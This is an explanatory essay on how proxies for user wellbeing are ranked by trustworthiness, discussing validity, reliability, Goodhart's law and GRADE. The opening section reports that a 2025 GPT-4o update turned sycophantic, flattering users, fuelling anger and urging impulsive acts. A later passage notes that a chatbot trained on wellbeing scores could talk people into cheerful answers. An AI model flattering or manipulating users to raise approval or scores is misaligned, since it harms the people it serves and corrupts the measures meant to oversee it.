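# How proxy measures of user wellbeing are ranked by trustworthiness

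## What a wellbeing proxy is and how the usual ranking runs

A wellbeing proxy is a measurable stand-in for how well a person's life is going. Companies, researchers and regulators use these proxies to judge whether a digital product, such as a social media feed or an AI chatbot, leaves its users better or worse off. Wellbeing here includes a person's feelings, satisfaction with life, relationships and capabilities, so it is broader than health or a good mood, and no instrument measures it directly. Proxies range from automatic logs of clicks and minutes, through thumbs-up buttons and questionnaires, to experiments that compare random groups of users. People who work with these proxies trust some much more than others.

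A 2025 product release shows why the order matters. In April of that year, OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who received the update with those of people on the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at in such tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees cited in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The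 model had become sycophantic, which included flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive acts.

None of the pre-release checks that OpenAI describes measured loneliness, mood or satisfaction with life, and the company had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the approval process. Anyone judging the update before its release could therefore see a higher return rate and more approval, but had no figure for whether users were lonelier. Which measure to trust depends partly on what wellbeing is.

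### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the standard division into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and each makes a different measurement seem the obvious choice.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham judged an experience by its duration and intensity, and a measure in his spirit would repeatedly ask people how they feel and add up the answers. Social scientists call this momentary affect, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) identifies it as the measure that matches hedonism. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant, the U-index, which records only how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. The standing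 objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy without their ever learning that the experiences are unreal. Most people still recoil from plugging in for life. If they are right to recoil, a lonely person whom a chatbot keeps pleasantly occupied could report excellent moods while lacking something that matters.

Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in actually getting what one wants, not just feeling that one has. Their view owes much of its influence to economics. Pleasure and pain are hard to observe and harder to compare between people, so economists took choices as evidence of preferences and treated the satisfaction of preferences as wellbeing. On that view, a log of what users click on and return to is close to a direct measure of wellbeing. Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows a problem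 with this view. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong craving every morning and real suffering if the craving goes unmet. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day and would score well on a measure of return visits, but hardly anyone thinks the addict's life has improved.

Some desire theorists count only desires about one's life as a whole, such as an addict's desire not to be addicted. The Happier Lives Institute matches this version with life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of how their life is going. Others count the desires a person would have with full information. Nobody can observe those, but settings a user chose deliberately, or later reports of regret, probably reflect them better than clicks do.

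According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment) is a list of this type. Self-determination theory, a psychological account of what drives wellbeing, includes competence alongside autonomy and relatedness. The natural measures are facts about a person's life, such as time spent with friends or what the person can do unaided, or questionnaires that cover each item on the list. The difficulty is deciding who writes the list and whether it is acceptable to apply it to a person who wants nothing on it.

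Dolan and Metcalfe, who write on how governments should measure wellbeing, observe that social policy has relied on objective lists and economics on preferences, while questionnaires about subjective wellbeing rest on mental states. Even within one account of wellbeing, there can be many measures to choose from. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, cite a count of 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing, the Aristotelian idea of flourishing, with 63 different measures between them.

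In practice, theories of wellbeing disagree less than they seem to. The Happier Lives Institute points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. Mostly the same things are good or bad for both momentary affect and life satisfaction, though a high income does more for life satisfaction than for daily mood. Loneliness is painful and is also a sign of missing relationships, so a hedonist and a list theorist would both want the score that was missing in April 2025. Only someone who equates wellbeing with revealed preference could do without it.

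### From behaviour to preference to wellbeing

Whichever account of wellbeing is right, wellbeing can't be measured directly. Gabriel and colleagues note that there is no tool for measuring pleasure, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable things they expect to correlate with wellbeing. By this definition, a person's own answer to "How happy are you?" is a proxy too. A good proxy has high validity, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, but validity often trades off against ease of measurement. Money, for example, is easy to count but often fails to translate into life satisfaction. Even a plausible proxy can be less informative than expected. In a study that Gabriel and colleagues cite, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing towards the end of life.

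For a digital product, the reasoning usually runs from behaviour to preference to wellbeing. If someone opens a chatbot every night at eleven, the log records the behaviour. To infer a preference, an analyst has to assume that the person opens the app because they want to use it, and not from habit or because a notification arrived. Inferring wellbeing also requires the assumption that what the person wants is good for them. OpenAI makes a version of this inference in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, but it watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

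Either link can fail. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short paper on recommender systems from a technology policy institute, treats engagement as ambiguous behaviour that may or may not reflect a real preference. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about the link from preference to wellbeing, and call for language models optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. They argue that when people bring a chatbot their relationships or hard decisions, what they want to hear often differs from what serves them best. Their example is someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A comforting answer wins approval each time, but over weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation, even if none of them is wrong.

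Signals differ in which assumptions they require. Inferring wellbeing from a click assumes both that the click reveals what the user prefers and that getting what they prefer is good for them. A thumbs-up or a survey answer requires only the second assumption, because the user states the preference. A questionnaire about the person's life requires neither, but it relies on people to report their own state accurately.

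### The usual order

The usual ladder roughly follows that sequence and then adds two rungs for how researchers organise the measurement. From least to most trusted:

1. Behavioural logs are automatic records of what users did: clicks, minutes, messages, and retention, which means whether or how often people come back. They cover every user and cost almost nothing.
2. In-product ratings are judgements that users volunteer inside the product, such as a thumbs-up or "see less like this". They are deliberate, but many users never give one.
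3. Item surveys put a question about one post, video or answer to a sample of users, for instance "Is this post worth your time?" The company picks the sample, usually at random, so the answers do not come only from the people keenest to give them.
4. Wellbeing scales ask about the person and leave the product out of it. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people say how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life".
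5. Repeated measurement puts the same scale to the same people two or more times, days or months apart, so that researchers can see who changed.
6. Randomised experiments with wellbeing outcomes assign users by chance to different versions of a product, or to a period without it, and compare their scores on a wellbeing scale afterwards.

The usual ranking mixes measures with study designs. Repeated measurement and randomised experiments are designs, and they need some measure to work on. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, for example, was an experiment, the highest-ranked design, but it used lower-ranked measures as outcomes. It could show that the update made people return and approve more, but not how much returning or approving benefited them.

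Some measures fall between levels of the ranking. One example is the session survey, which asks people at the start of a visit about their previous visit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that one platform recommended session surveys as a middle option between questions about single items and questions about broad attitudes.

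Scores that software computes from text have no agreed place in the ranking. A program can estimate a user's mood from the words of a conversation, or grade a chatbot's replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing. Such scores resemble behavioural logs in cost and coverage, but they are meant to track the same thing as wellbeing scales. Gabriel and colleagues list conversational signals and wearable devices as possible sources of wellbeing data, alongside self-reported happiness. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful in *Positive AI*. They regard self-report as the best way to measure wellbeing, and they find the research on whether behavioural data can replace it limited and inconclusive. Docherty and Biega relay a related warning that behavioural traces never simply reflect a person's traits, because the device and the situation also shape the data. Anderson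 and colleagues accept that somebody still has to validate markers in a chatbot's replies against outcomes that matter.

It is safest to rank a score near the bottom, with the logs, until someone has compared it with what people report about themselves. A score that closely tracks questionnaire answers could reasonably rank just below the questionnaire.

### Who has proposed which part

The ranking above combines works written for other purposes, and no standards body has published it. The nearest formal document is IEEE 7010, published by an engineering association, which van der Maden and colleagues mention as a wellbeing framework for AI. It guides the assessment of a system's effects but does not rank proxies by trustworthiness.

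Much of the reasoning behind the usual ranking comes from Gabriel and colleagues. Besides describing the trade-off between validity and ease, they warn that most wellbeing metrics rest on correlates, and that an intervention designed around a correlation may fail in practice unless the link is causal. This is why the ranking puts experiments at the top. Gabriel and colleagues do not rank individual product signals.

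The classes of signal come mostly from a workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which sorts platform metrics into retention, engagement, quality metrics, item-level surveys, user-level surveys and user controls. The ladder combines retention and engagement as behavioural logs. It leaves out quality metrics because they score a post or video independently of who sees it. It treats user controls as in-product ratings, though the paper counts a public "like" as engagement. The paper's user-level surveys cover both satisfaction with the platform and wellbeing, which the ladder separates. The paper does not rank its six classes by trustworthiness. Cunningham and colleagues often ask whether a signal helps retention, which is a different question from whether retention tracks wellbeing. They report that little is public about using user-level surveys to steer content towards wellbeing.

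Anderson and colleagues treat a user's approval at the end of a turn as an incomplete proxy and want to add opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later. For studies, they suggest two existing questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, which measures flourishing. They also rank possible training signals by cost. Markers that a program can score on a single reply are cheapest, models that predict how a conversation will turn out cost more, and comparisons of whole conversations by their later outcomes cost most. Cost and trustworthiness are different things, but they rise together here because the expense comes from finding out what happened to people afterwards.

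Only the Knight-Georgetown Institute explicitly states something like an order of trust, and its order differs from the usual ranking. It considers the controls and settings that users choose for themselves the most robust evidence, where such evidence exists. Otherwise, it turns to the accounts people follow, to surveys, and to predictions that extend survey answers to users who gave none. It does not consider short-term engagement sufficient. The usual ranking, by contrast, places a button such as "see less like this" below a survey.

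The two rankings differ because they are meant to measure different things. The Knight-Georgetown Institute is looking for users' considered, forward-looking preferences, and a setting that someone deliberately changed is good evidence of those. It is weaker evidence of how that person's life is going, and it comes only from the fraction of users who change their settings. To check whether a platform serves long-term preferences, the institute itself looks to external surveys that ask people whether they regret their time there.

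## What justifies placing one proxy above another

Choosing between the Knight-Georgetown Institute's order and the usual ladder takes the reasons behind each, and most of those reasons come down to six properties of a proxy:

- Validity: it reflects wellbeing and not something else.
- Reliability: it gives the same result when nothing has changed.
- Response to real causes: it moves when something makes people's lives better or worse, and otherwise stays put.
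- Sensitivity: it can detect a real change with the sample and time available.
- Coverage and comparability: it exists for everyone who matters to the decision, and the same score means the same thing for each of them.
- Resistance to being optimised: it stays informative after a company starts trying to raise it.

Cost does not justify ranking one proxy above another. A year-long experiment costs more than a click log, which limits what a team can afford, but a higher price does not make a measure more accurate. If a cheap measure passes the same tests as an expensive one, a team has no reason to pay for the expensive one.

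### Validity

Nobody can compare a proxy with wellbeing itself, so psychologists check measures against one another. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske called for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing, and discriminant evidence is the absence of close agreement with measures meant for something else.

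Some convergent evidence supports loneliness questionnaires. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* compares people's own scores with the scores informants gave them on the same questionnaires. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-reports and informants' ratings have different weaknesses, so this much agreement suggests that both pick up loneliness, although informants may partly be repeating what the person has told them.

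Discriminant evidence depends more on the pattern of correlations than on the size of any one. *Single-Item Happiness Measure Features Adequate Validity Among Adolescents* reports that a single question about happiness correlated at 0.62 with a wellbeing scale, 0.56 with life satisfaction and 0.32 with support from family. That is roughly the right order, since family support may contribute to happiness but is distinct from it. But the evidence is weaker because all of these measures are questionnaires.

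The weakness is shared method bias, a correlation that arises because two measures were collected in the same way. Campbell and Fiske treat every test score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in two ways, through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as closely as repeated ratings of a single trait would. Yet the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The classmates' general impression of each child probably influenced every rating.

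To separate trait from method, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods, put all the correlations in one table and make four checks:

1. Two methods aimed at the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than two measures that have neither trait nor method in common.
3. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method.
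4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is in use.

Suppose a company asks chatbot users how lonely they are and how much they like the chatbot, and asks a friend of each user the same questions about that user. If users' answers about loneliness correlate more strongly with their own answers about the chatbot than with their friends' answers about loneliness, the survey fails the third check. It may mostly measure whether someone tends to give cheerful answers. Campbell and Fiske thought most measures of individual differences would fail this check.

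Research on phones and mental health is especially exposed to this bias. *Mobile Phone Use and Mental Health*, a review, found that the vast majority of studies relied on self-reports for both phone use and its supposed effects, and only twelve measured the amount of use objectively. Someone in low spirits might overestimate their hours on the phone and also report more distress, which would produce a correlation even if phone use had no effect on mood. People are also poor at estimating their use in general. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported use correlated only moderately with logged use.

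If a log replaces one of the two self-reports, the measures no longer share a method. Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, using a quarter of a million days of logged phone use from more than 10,000 adults. They found little evidence of strong links with mental wellbeing in either direction. This result fits the suspicion that shared method inflated earlier correlations, but does not prove it, because a log can miss differences in what people do on their phones and why.

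### Reliability

Reliability is easier to test than validity. To test reliability, researchers can give the same measure twice within a short period or check whether questions meant to capture the same thing get similar answers. Campbell and Fiske place the two on a continuum, with reliability as agreement between the most similar methods of measuring the same thing and validity as agreement between the most different ones.

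Internal consistency and stability over time can give very different impressions of a measure's reliability. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who talk to AI characters on the app Character.AI, combined six questions into a wellbeing score. Its internal consistency was high, at 0.88 in the first wave and 0.89 in the second, but these figures measure agreement between questions at one sitting, not stability over time. A German panel survey asks people how often they felt angry, worried, happy and sad in the past four weeks. When researchers repeated those questions after four to seven weeks, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.54, according to *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany*. People's feelings change over a month, so some of the difference must be real, and 0.54 probably understates the scale's reliability.

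Poor reliability makes relationships look weaker than they are, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of target)

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not random error. Random error weakens the observed correlation between two measures because it adds variation they don't share. Suppose the true correlation between a proxy and life satisfaction is 0.5, the proxy has a reliability of 0.6 and the life satisfaction scale has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32. At these reliabilities, even a proxy with a true correlation of 1 would have an observed correlation of only about 0.65.

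Attenuation can reverse the ranking of two proxies, so an analyst who compares their raw correlations can pick the wrong one. For example, a behavioural log might have a true correlation of only 0.4 with life satisfaction but a reliability of 0.99, meaning it has almost no random error. Its observed correlation would be 0.4 × √(0.99 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33, slightly above that of the proxy with the stronger true relationship.

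The formula can also be used to estimate a true correlation from an observed one. For the schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 and the word test had a reliability of 0.28, so the observed correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.27. Noise therefore explains some of the disagreement between the two measures, but not most of it. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. Shared method bias violates this assumption and can raise the observed correlation between two questionnaires even while noise lowers it.

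High reliability alone is no reason to trust a measure. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) tested how consistently language models classify a user's state from a conversation. Among the features it groups under engagement, it reports a reliability of 0.998 for message word count and 0.44 for changes in the rhythm of the conversation. But a message's word count may have nothing to do with how the user feels.

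### Response to real causes of change

A proxy can be valid and reliable across a population and still be a poor guide to action, because changing the proxy may not change the outcome it predicts. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a guide to judging medical evidence, gives the example of coffee and pancreatic cancer. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee were more likely to have the disease, but the actual cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Coffee drinking would have been a fair predictor of who was at risk, but persuading people to switch to tea would not have prevented the cancers.

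Researchers can test a proxy with randomized experiments. They change something known to affect wellbeing and check whether the proxy moves in the same direction. They also change something that should affect only the proxy, such as the number of notifications, and check whether wellbeing stays the same. Each experiment tests only one kind of change, so confidence in a proxy as a surrogate for wellbeing has to come from many experiments.

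Studies without an intervention leave the question open. Van Swearingen and Hull (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Hull's employer, over four weeks. People who used it on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes had somewhat better psychological functioning and a stronger working alliance with the chatbot at the end, after adjusting for where they began. The number of messages they sent predicted neither. Each significant measure of use accounted for only 0.58% to 2.15% of the remaining variation, so none would be much help in predicting an individual user's outcome. Users also chose how much to use Ash, so people who were already improving may have been more inclined to keep going. The study therefore doesn't show that persuading people to open the app more often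 would help them.

### Sensitivity

Even a measure that captures the right thing is of little use for a decision if it cannot detect a change in time. To test this sensitivity, researchers can take a change that larger or longer studies have shown to be real and check how often the proxy detects it with the planned sample and duration. The required sample depends on the size of the effect and how much scores vary between people.

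The period a question covers also matters. If a company ran a one-week test and used the German questions, which ask about feelings over the past four weeks, three of those weeks would fall before the change. An effect on mood could then show up at about a quarter of its real size, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the product was harmless.

Researchers often give up some validity to gain sensitivity. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of two treatments for a narrowed heart valve. Patients care about whether their symptoms return over the years, but none of the eligible trials had measured that. They had measured valve area at 30 months, because patients with larger valve areas generally have fewer symptoms. The reviewers used valve area and, partly for that reason, lowered their confidence in the conclusion. Similarly, daily return visits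 appeal to a product team because they respond within days, while life satisfaction may take months to change, if it changes at all.

### Coverage and comparability across people

Coverage depends partly on who is missing from the data. If only the keenest users press a thumbs-up button, its average describes only them. A company can test for this by using something it knows about all users to compare those who gave a rating with those who did not, and by surveying some of those who did not.

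Comparability is harder to establish, because people can all answer the same question and mean different things. One check is whether a measure relates to other measures in the same way in different groups. The adolescents' happiness question correlated with life satisfaction at 0.61 in Scotland but 0.48 in Portugal, and with quality of life at 0.58 in Scotland but 0.33 in Portugal. The question may mean different things to adolescents in the two countries, but the gaps could also appear if scores in Portugal were less reliable or varied less.

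Besides accounts of wellbeing based on feelings or flourishing, Docherty and Biega describe structural accounts, in which a measure also has to capture income, housing, local pollution and access to health care. They argue that this makes it hard to build any metric that compares people fairly across very unequal circumstances. The same score from a comfortable user and a poor one may reflect different lives or different expectations.

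Random assignment partly addresses differences in how individuals use a scale. In a large enough experiment, both groups contain much the same mix of people, so these differences should roughly cancel out when researchers compare the averages. It does not help researchers rank countries or compare users of two apps who chose them for different reasons.

### Resistance to being optimised

The criteria so far cover proxies that people only observe. Companies also use proxies as targets, which can change what the proxies mean. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity in the data tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize the idea in *On Goodhart's law, with an application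 to value alignment* by treating a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy.

For a social feed, let engagement E with a post be the sum of two parts, E = V + C. V is the value of the post to the person who sees it. C is compulsion, meaning whatever makes people engage without benefiting them. Suppose V and C are independent, both average zero across posts, and both have a variance of 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores. The average amount of V that comes with one extra unit of E is:

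variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of C) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2

Half of any extra engagement is value, so ranking posts by engagement does some good. Suppose the system's search for engagement turns up new kinds of post that differ much more in how compulsive they are, which raises the variance of C to 4. One extra unit of E then corresponds to only 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1/5 of a unit of V.

Independence is a generous assumption, since the most compulsive posts may also be the least valuable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the calculation to a goal and a discrepancy that are correlated. If their covariance is c, and a and b are the variances of V and C, the share becomes (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c). The paper proves its result for a goal that varies more than the discrepancy, but the formula also holds when the discrepancy varies more, because it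 is the ordinary slope of a regression line. The table applies the formula to a post whose engagement is two SDs above average, assuming that V and C follow bell curves.

| Variance of C | Covariance of V and C | V per extra unit of E | Correlation of V and E | E of the post | Expected V of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.45 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
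| 4 | −1.5 | −1/4 | −0.35 | 2.83 | −0.71 |

Between the first row and the second, the engagement of a highly ranked post rises by more than half while its value to the user falls by more than a third. A team that watched only engagement would think the feed had improved. They would make the same mistake if they relied on a validation study from before the change, because the correlation of 0.71 no longer holds. In the last row, compulsive posts tend to have no value or negative value, so higher engagement goes with lower value to the user.

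How far optimisation can safely go also depends on how often extreme values of C occur. If C follows a bell curve, V keeps rising with E, although the correlation between them fades towards zero among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if C has a heavier tail than V, so that extreme compulsion is much more common than extreme value, pushing E higher can become useless or harmful. They derive a rough limit for such cases: with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% of options may be counter-productive, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows a user a few dozen posts out of many thousands is far more selective than that. Whether compulsion has such a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common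 heavy tails are in practice.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail as a target, three of which matter most for wellbeing proxies.

Selection on noise happens whenever someone picks the top scorers on an imperfect measure. In the first row of the table, half of the chosen post's high engagement is compulsion, though nobody has tampered with anything. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. A commenter objects, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that the effect does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that including it makes the definition very broad. Goodhart did write about regularities that collapse under pressure, and here the regularity holds. Either way, a team that picks the top scorers should expect them to be worse than their scores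 suggest.

A broken causal link is the same problem as in the coffee example. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes test scores, which raises the measure without affecting learning. An app could similarly raise return visits by sending more notifications. If people used to return because they found the app useful, their visits were some evidence of value, but visits prompted by notifications look the same in the log.

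Third parties can game a proxy to serve their own goals. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations on a platform that ranks by engagement. Creators can raise engagement through quality, which users like, or through tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort and make users worse off. Users don't open a post if they expect it to leave them worse off overall, so creators have a reason to add tricks up to that point, and to add quality mainly to make the tricks tolerable. In the model, higher-quality posts also tend to contain more tricks, and the researchers found the same pattern in Twitter data. Users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended posts at random. Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

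Better use of the same data can reduce some of the loss. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform where most users want popular content and a minority wants niche content. Optimising for engagement can greatly reduce the value users get, but a platform that starts by offering everyone a mix learns who prefers what. A patient enough platform can come close to the best possible value and engagement. The model does not cover gaming, because it has no creators who adapt their posts to the metric.

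To test whether a proxy resists gaming, a company has to measure its link to wellbeing again after optimisation, using a wellbeing measure that the system was not trained to raise. Any proxy in the ranking can be gamed. A life satisfaction questionnaire is hard to game when the system is not trained on its scores, but a chatbot trained to raise them might learn to talk people into cheerful answers.

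### Why the criteria give only a partial order

One proxy clearly outranks another only if it is at least as good on all six criteria and better on at least one. Some pairs meet this standard. For example, asking a random sample of users a question is better than asking an equal number of volunteers the same question, because the coverage is better and nothing else is worse. In many other pairs, neither proxy clearly outranks the other. A log of return visits is more reliable than a life satisfaction scale, covers more people and reacts faster, but the scale is more valid and, as long as nobody trains on it, less exposed to optimisation.

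Coverage and accuracy can conflict even between versions of one measure. *Living with AI Companions* took its six questions from a longer inventory, one for each aspect of wellbeing, to spare participants effort. Short questionnaires are easier to finish, which should improve coverage, but they are somewhat less accurate. In the loneliness study, agreement with informants' scores was 0.61 for a 20-question scale and 0.49 for one direct question. Random error probably explains some of the gap, since a single answer contains more of it than an average of twenty.

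When one proxy is better on some criteria and worse on others, ranking them requires deciding how much each criterion counts. That depends on what the measure is for, so a claim that a proxy is trustworthy is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome, the population and the decision.

Guyatt and colleagues describe a way for medical reviewers to judge how direct their evidence is. Reviewers first write down the population, intervention, comparison and outcome they care about, then ask how closely the available studies match. The same trial can therefore be more direct evidence for one reader than for another. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly invited some of its more than 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy and left the others uninvited. The invitation cut the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never came. This result is direct evidence for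 a health ministry considering an invitation programme, but indirect evidence for a patient who wants to know what the procedure would do for them. Among Norwegians who did attend, the estimated reduction was 45%.

The same applies to a feature that reminds people to take a break from an app. An experiment that switches it on for a random half of users measures the effect of releasing it, including on people who dismiss the reminder. It provides less evidence about the effect of taking the breaks. Similarly, a setting that a user deliberately chose is close to direct evidence of their considered preferences, but only indirect evidence about their life.

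### The comparison with GRADE in medicine

Medicine has the most developed method for ranking evidence without treating the ranking as final. Reviewers and guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they can be about a treatment's effect, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, because even after statistical adjustment, people who received a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that affect the outcome.

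Reviewers then adjust the default for stated reasons. Schünemann and Higgins, in guidance for the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, list five grounds for lowering it: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. The main grounds for raising it are a large effect and a dose-response gradient, meaning that a larger dose produces a larger effect. In the version Guyatt and colleagues describe, evidence from well-conducted observational studies can move up one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. Infants who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which is enough to move that evidence up one level.

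The treatment of surrogate outcomes applies most directly to wellbeing proxies. Reviewers lower the rating by one level if the surrogate is likely to predict what patients care about, and by two if the connection is remote. For patients with kidney failure, bone density is a fairly good guide to fractures, so reviewers might lower the rating by one level. Blood calcium and phosphate are a poor guide, so they lower it by two.

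Critics of evidence hierarchies object that a fixed order gets obvious cases wrong. Insulin was clearly effective in diabetic ketoacidosis without a randomised trial, because patients almost always did badly before it. A database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, with no control group, gives high-certainty evidence that the procedure causes bleeding in about 1.6 cases per 1,000, because such bleeding hardly ever occurs otherwise within the same 30 days. Under GRADE, the order is only a starting point for reviewers who know only the study design, and both cases are recognised reasons to depart from it. This answers the objection for dramatic effects, but it helps less with digital products, whose effects on wellbeing are rarely large enough to rule out other explanations.

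Another objection is that the adjustments bring back the subjective judgement that a hierarchy was supposed to remove. Guyatt and colleagues concede much of this. They see no definitive way to decide how many flaws make a study high-risk, and they cite reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three. They also report that independent users of a leading tool for judging bias in trials often disagree with each other. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* defends the system as reproducible and transparent. The evidence of disagreement weakens the claim of reproducibility more than the claim of transparency. If a reviewer writes "lowered one level because the outcome was a surrogate", a reader can dispute that step without rejecting the whole rating.

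The starting levels are also a choice. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high, and only observational studies at low. Guyatt and colleagues start every non-randomised study at low. They argue that the choice should make little difference to the final rating, because a method that starts higher has to subtract more for bias later.

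The rungs on the ladder of wellbeing proxies can work as defaults, as GRADE's starting levels do. The levels themselves can't be copied across, because GRADE rates a body of evidence about one outcome, while the ladder mixes measures with study designs. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o in April 2025 would start at "high" because it was an experiment, and it could stay there as evidence of whether people came back more often. To use it as evidence of whether they were better off, a reviewer would have to lower the rating for indirectness, by one level if returning and approving usually go with a better life, and by two if they often do not.

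## Behavioural logs of clicks, time spent and return visits

Companies don't observe return visits directly. Each time a user does something, a server records the account number, the time, the item on the screen and the action. Analysts then turn these records into metrics. To count visits, they have to decide how long a pause ends one, and a common rule is half an hour without activity. To count minutes, they have to decide how to treat a chat window left open over lunch. Two companies that make different choices can report different "time spent" for identical behaviour.

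Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as a user's action on an item, such as a click, a comment or the seconds spent looking at it. Retention describes the user rather than the item, and platforms count it by day, month or session. Ranking algorithms use predicted engagement to order a feed. Product teams usually compare clicks over a week or two before they launch a feature, and may then spend six to twelve months comparing its users with a group that never received it. The company as a whole may also set a target for daily active users.

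A typical ranking algorithm multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, and another has a 10% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a comment. If a comment counts five times as much as a click, the scores are 0.35 and 0.25, and the first post ranks higher. If a comment counts fifteen times as much, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, and the second post ranks higher. The weights therefore reflect a judgement about what each action means. Platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find them. Experiments can test only a few combinations, and comparisons between users who behaved differently also pick up other differences between them.

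Ranking by engagement raises use. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Yet changes to ranking typically move broad measures, such as wellbeing and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, an estimate based partly on the 2020 experiments. Time spent can evidently change a lot while self-reported wellbeing hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues caution against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, partly because experiments on individual users miss changes in what publishers produce.

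### Habit, self-control and missing alternatives

Economists have most closely studied the inference that a user who did something wanted to do it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that is run solely for its users' welfare but can observe only their engagement. Any failure in the model therefore comes from inferring preferences from behaviour, not from greed.

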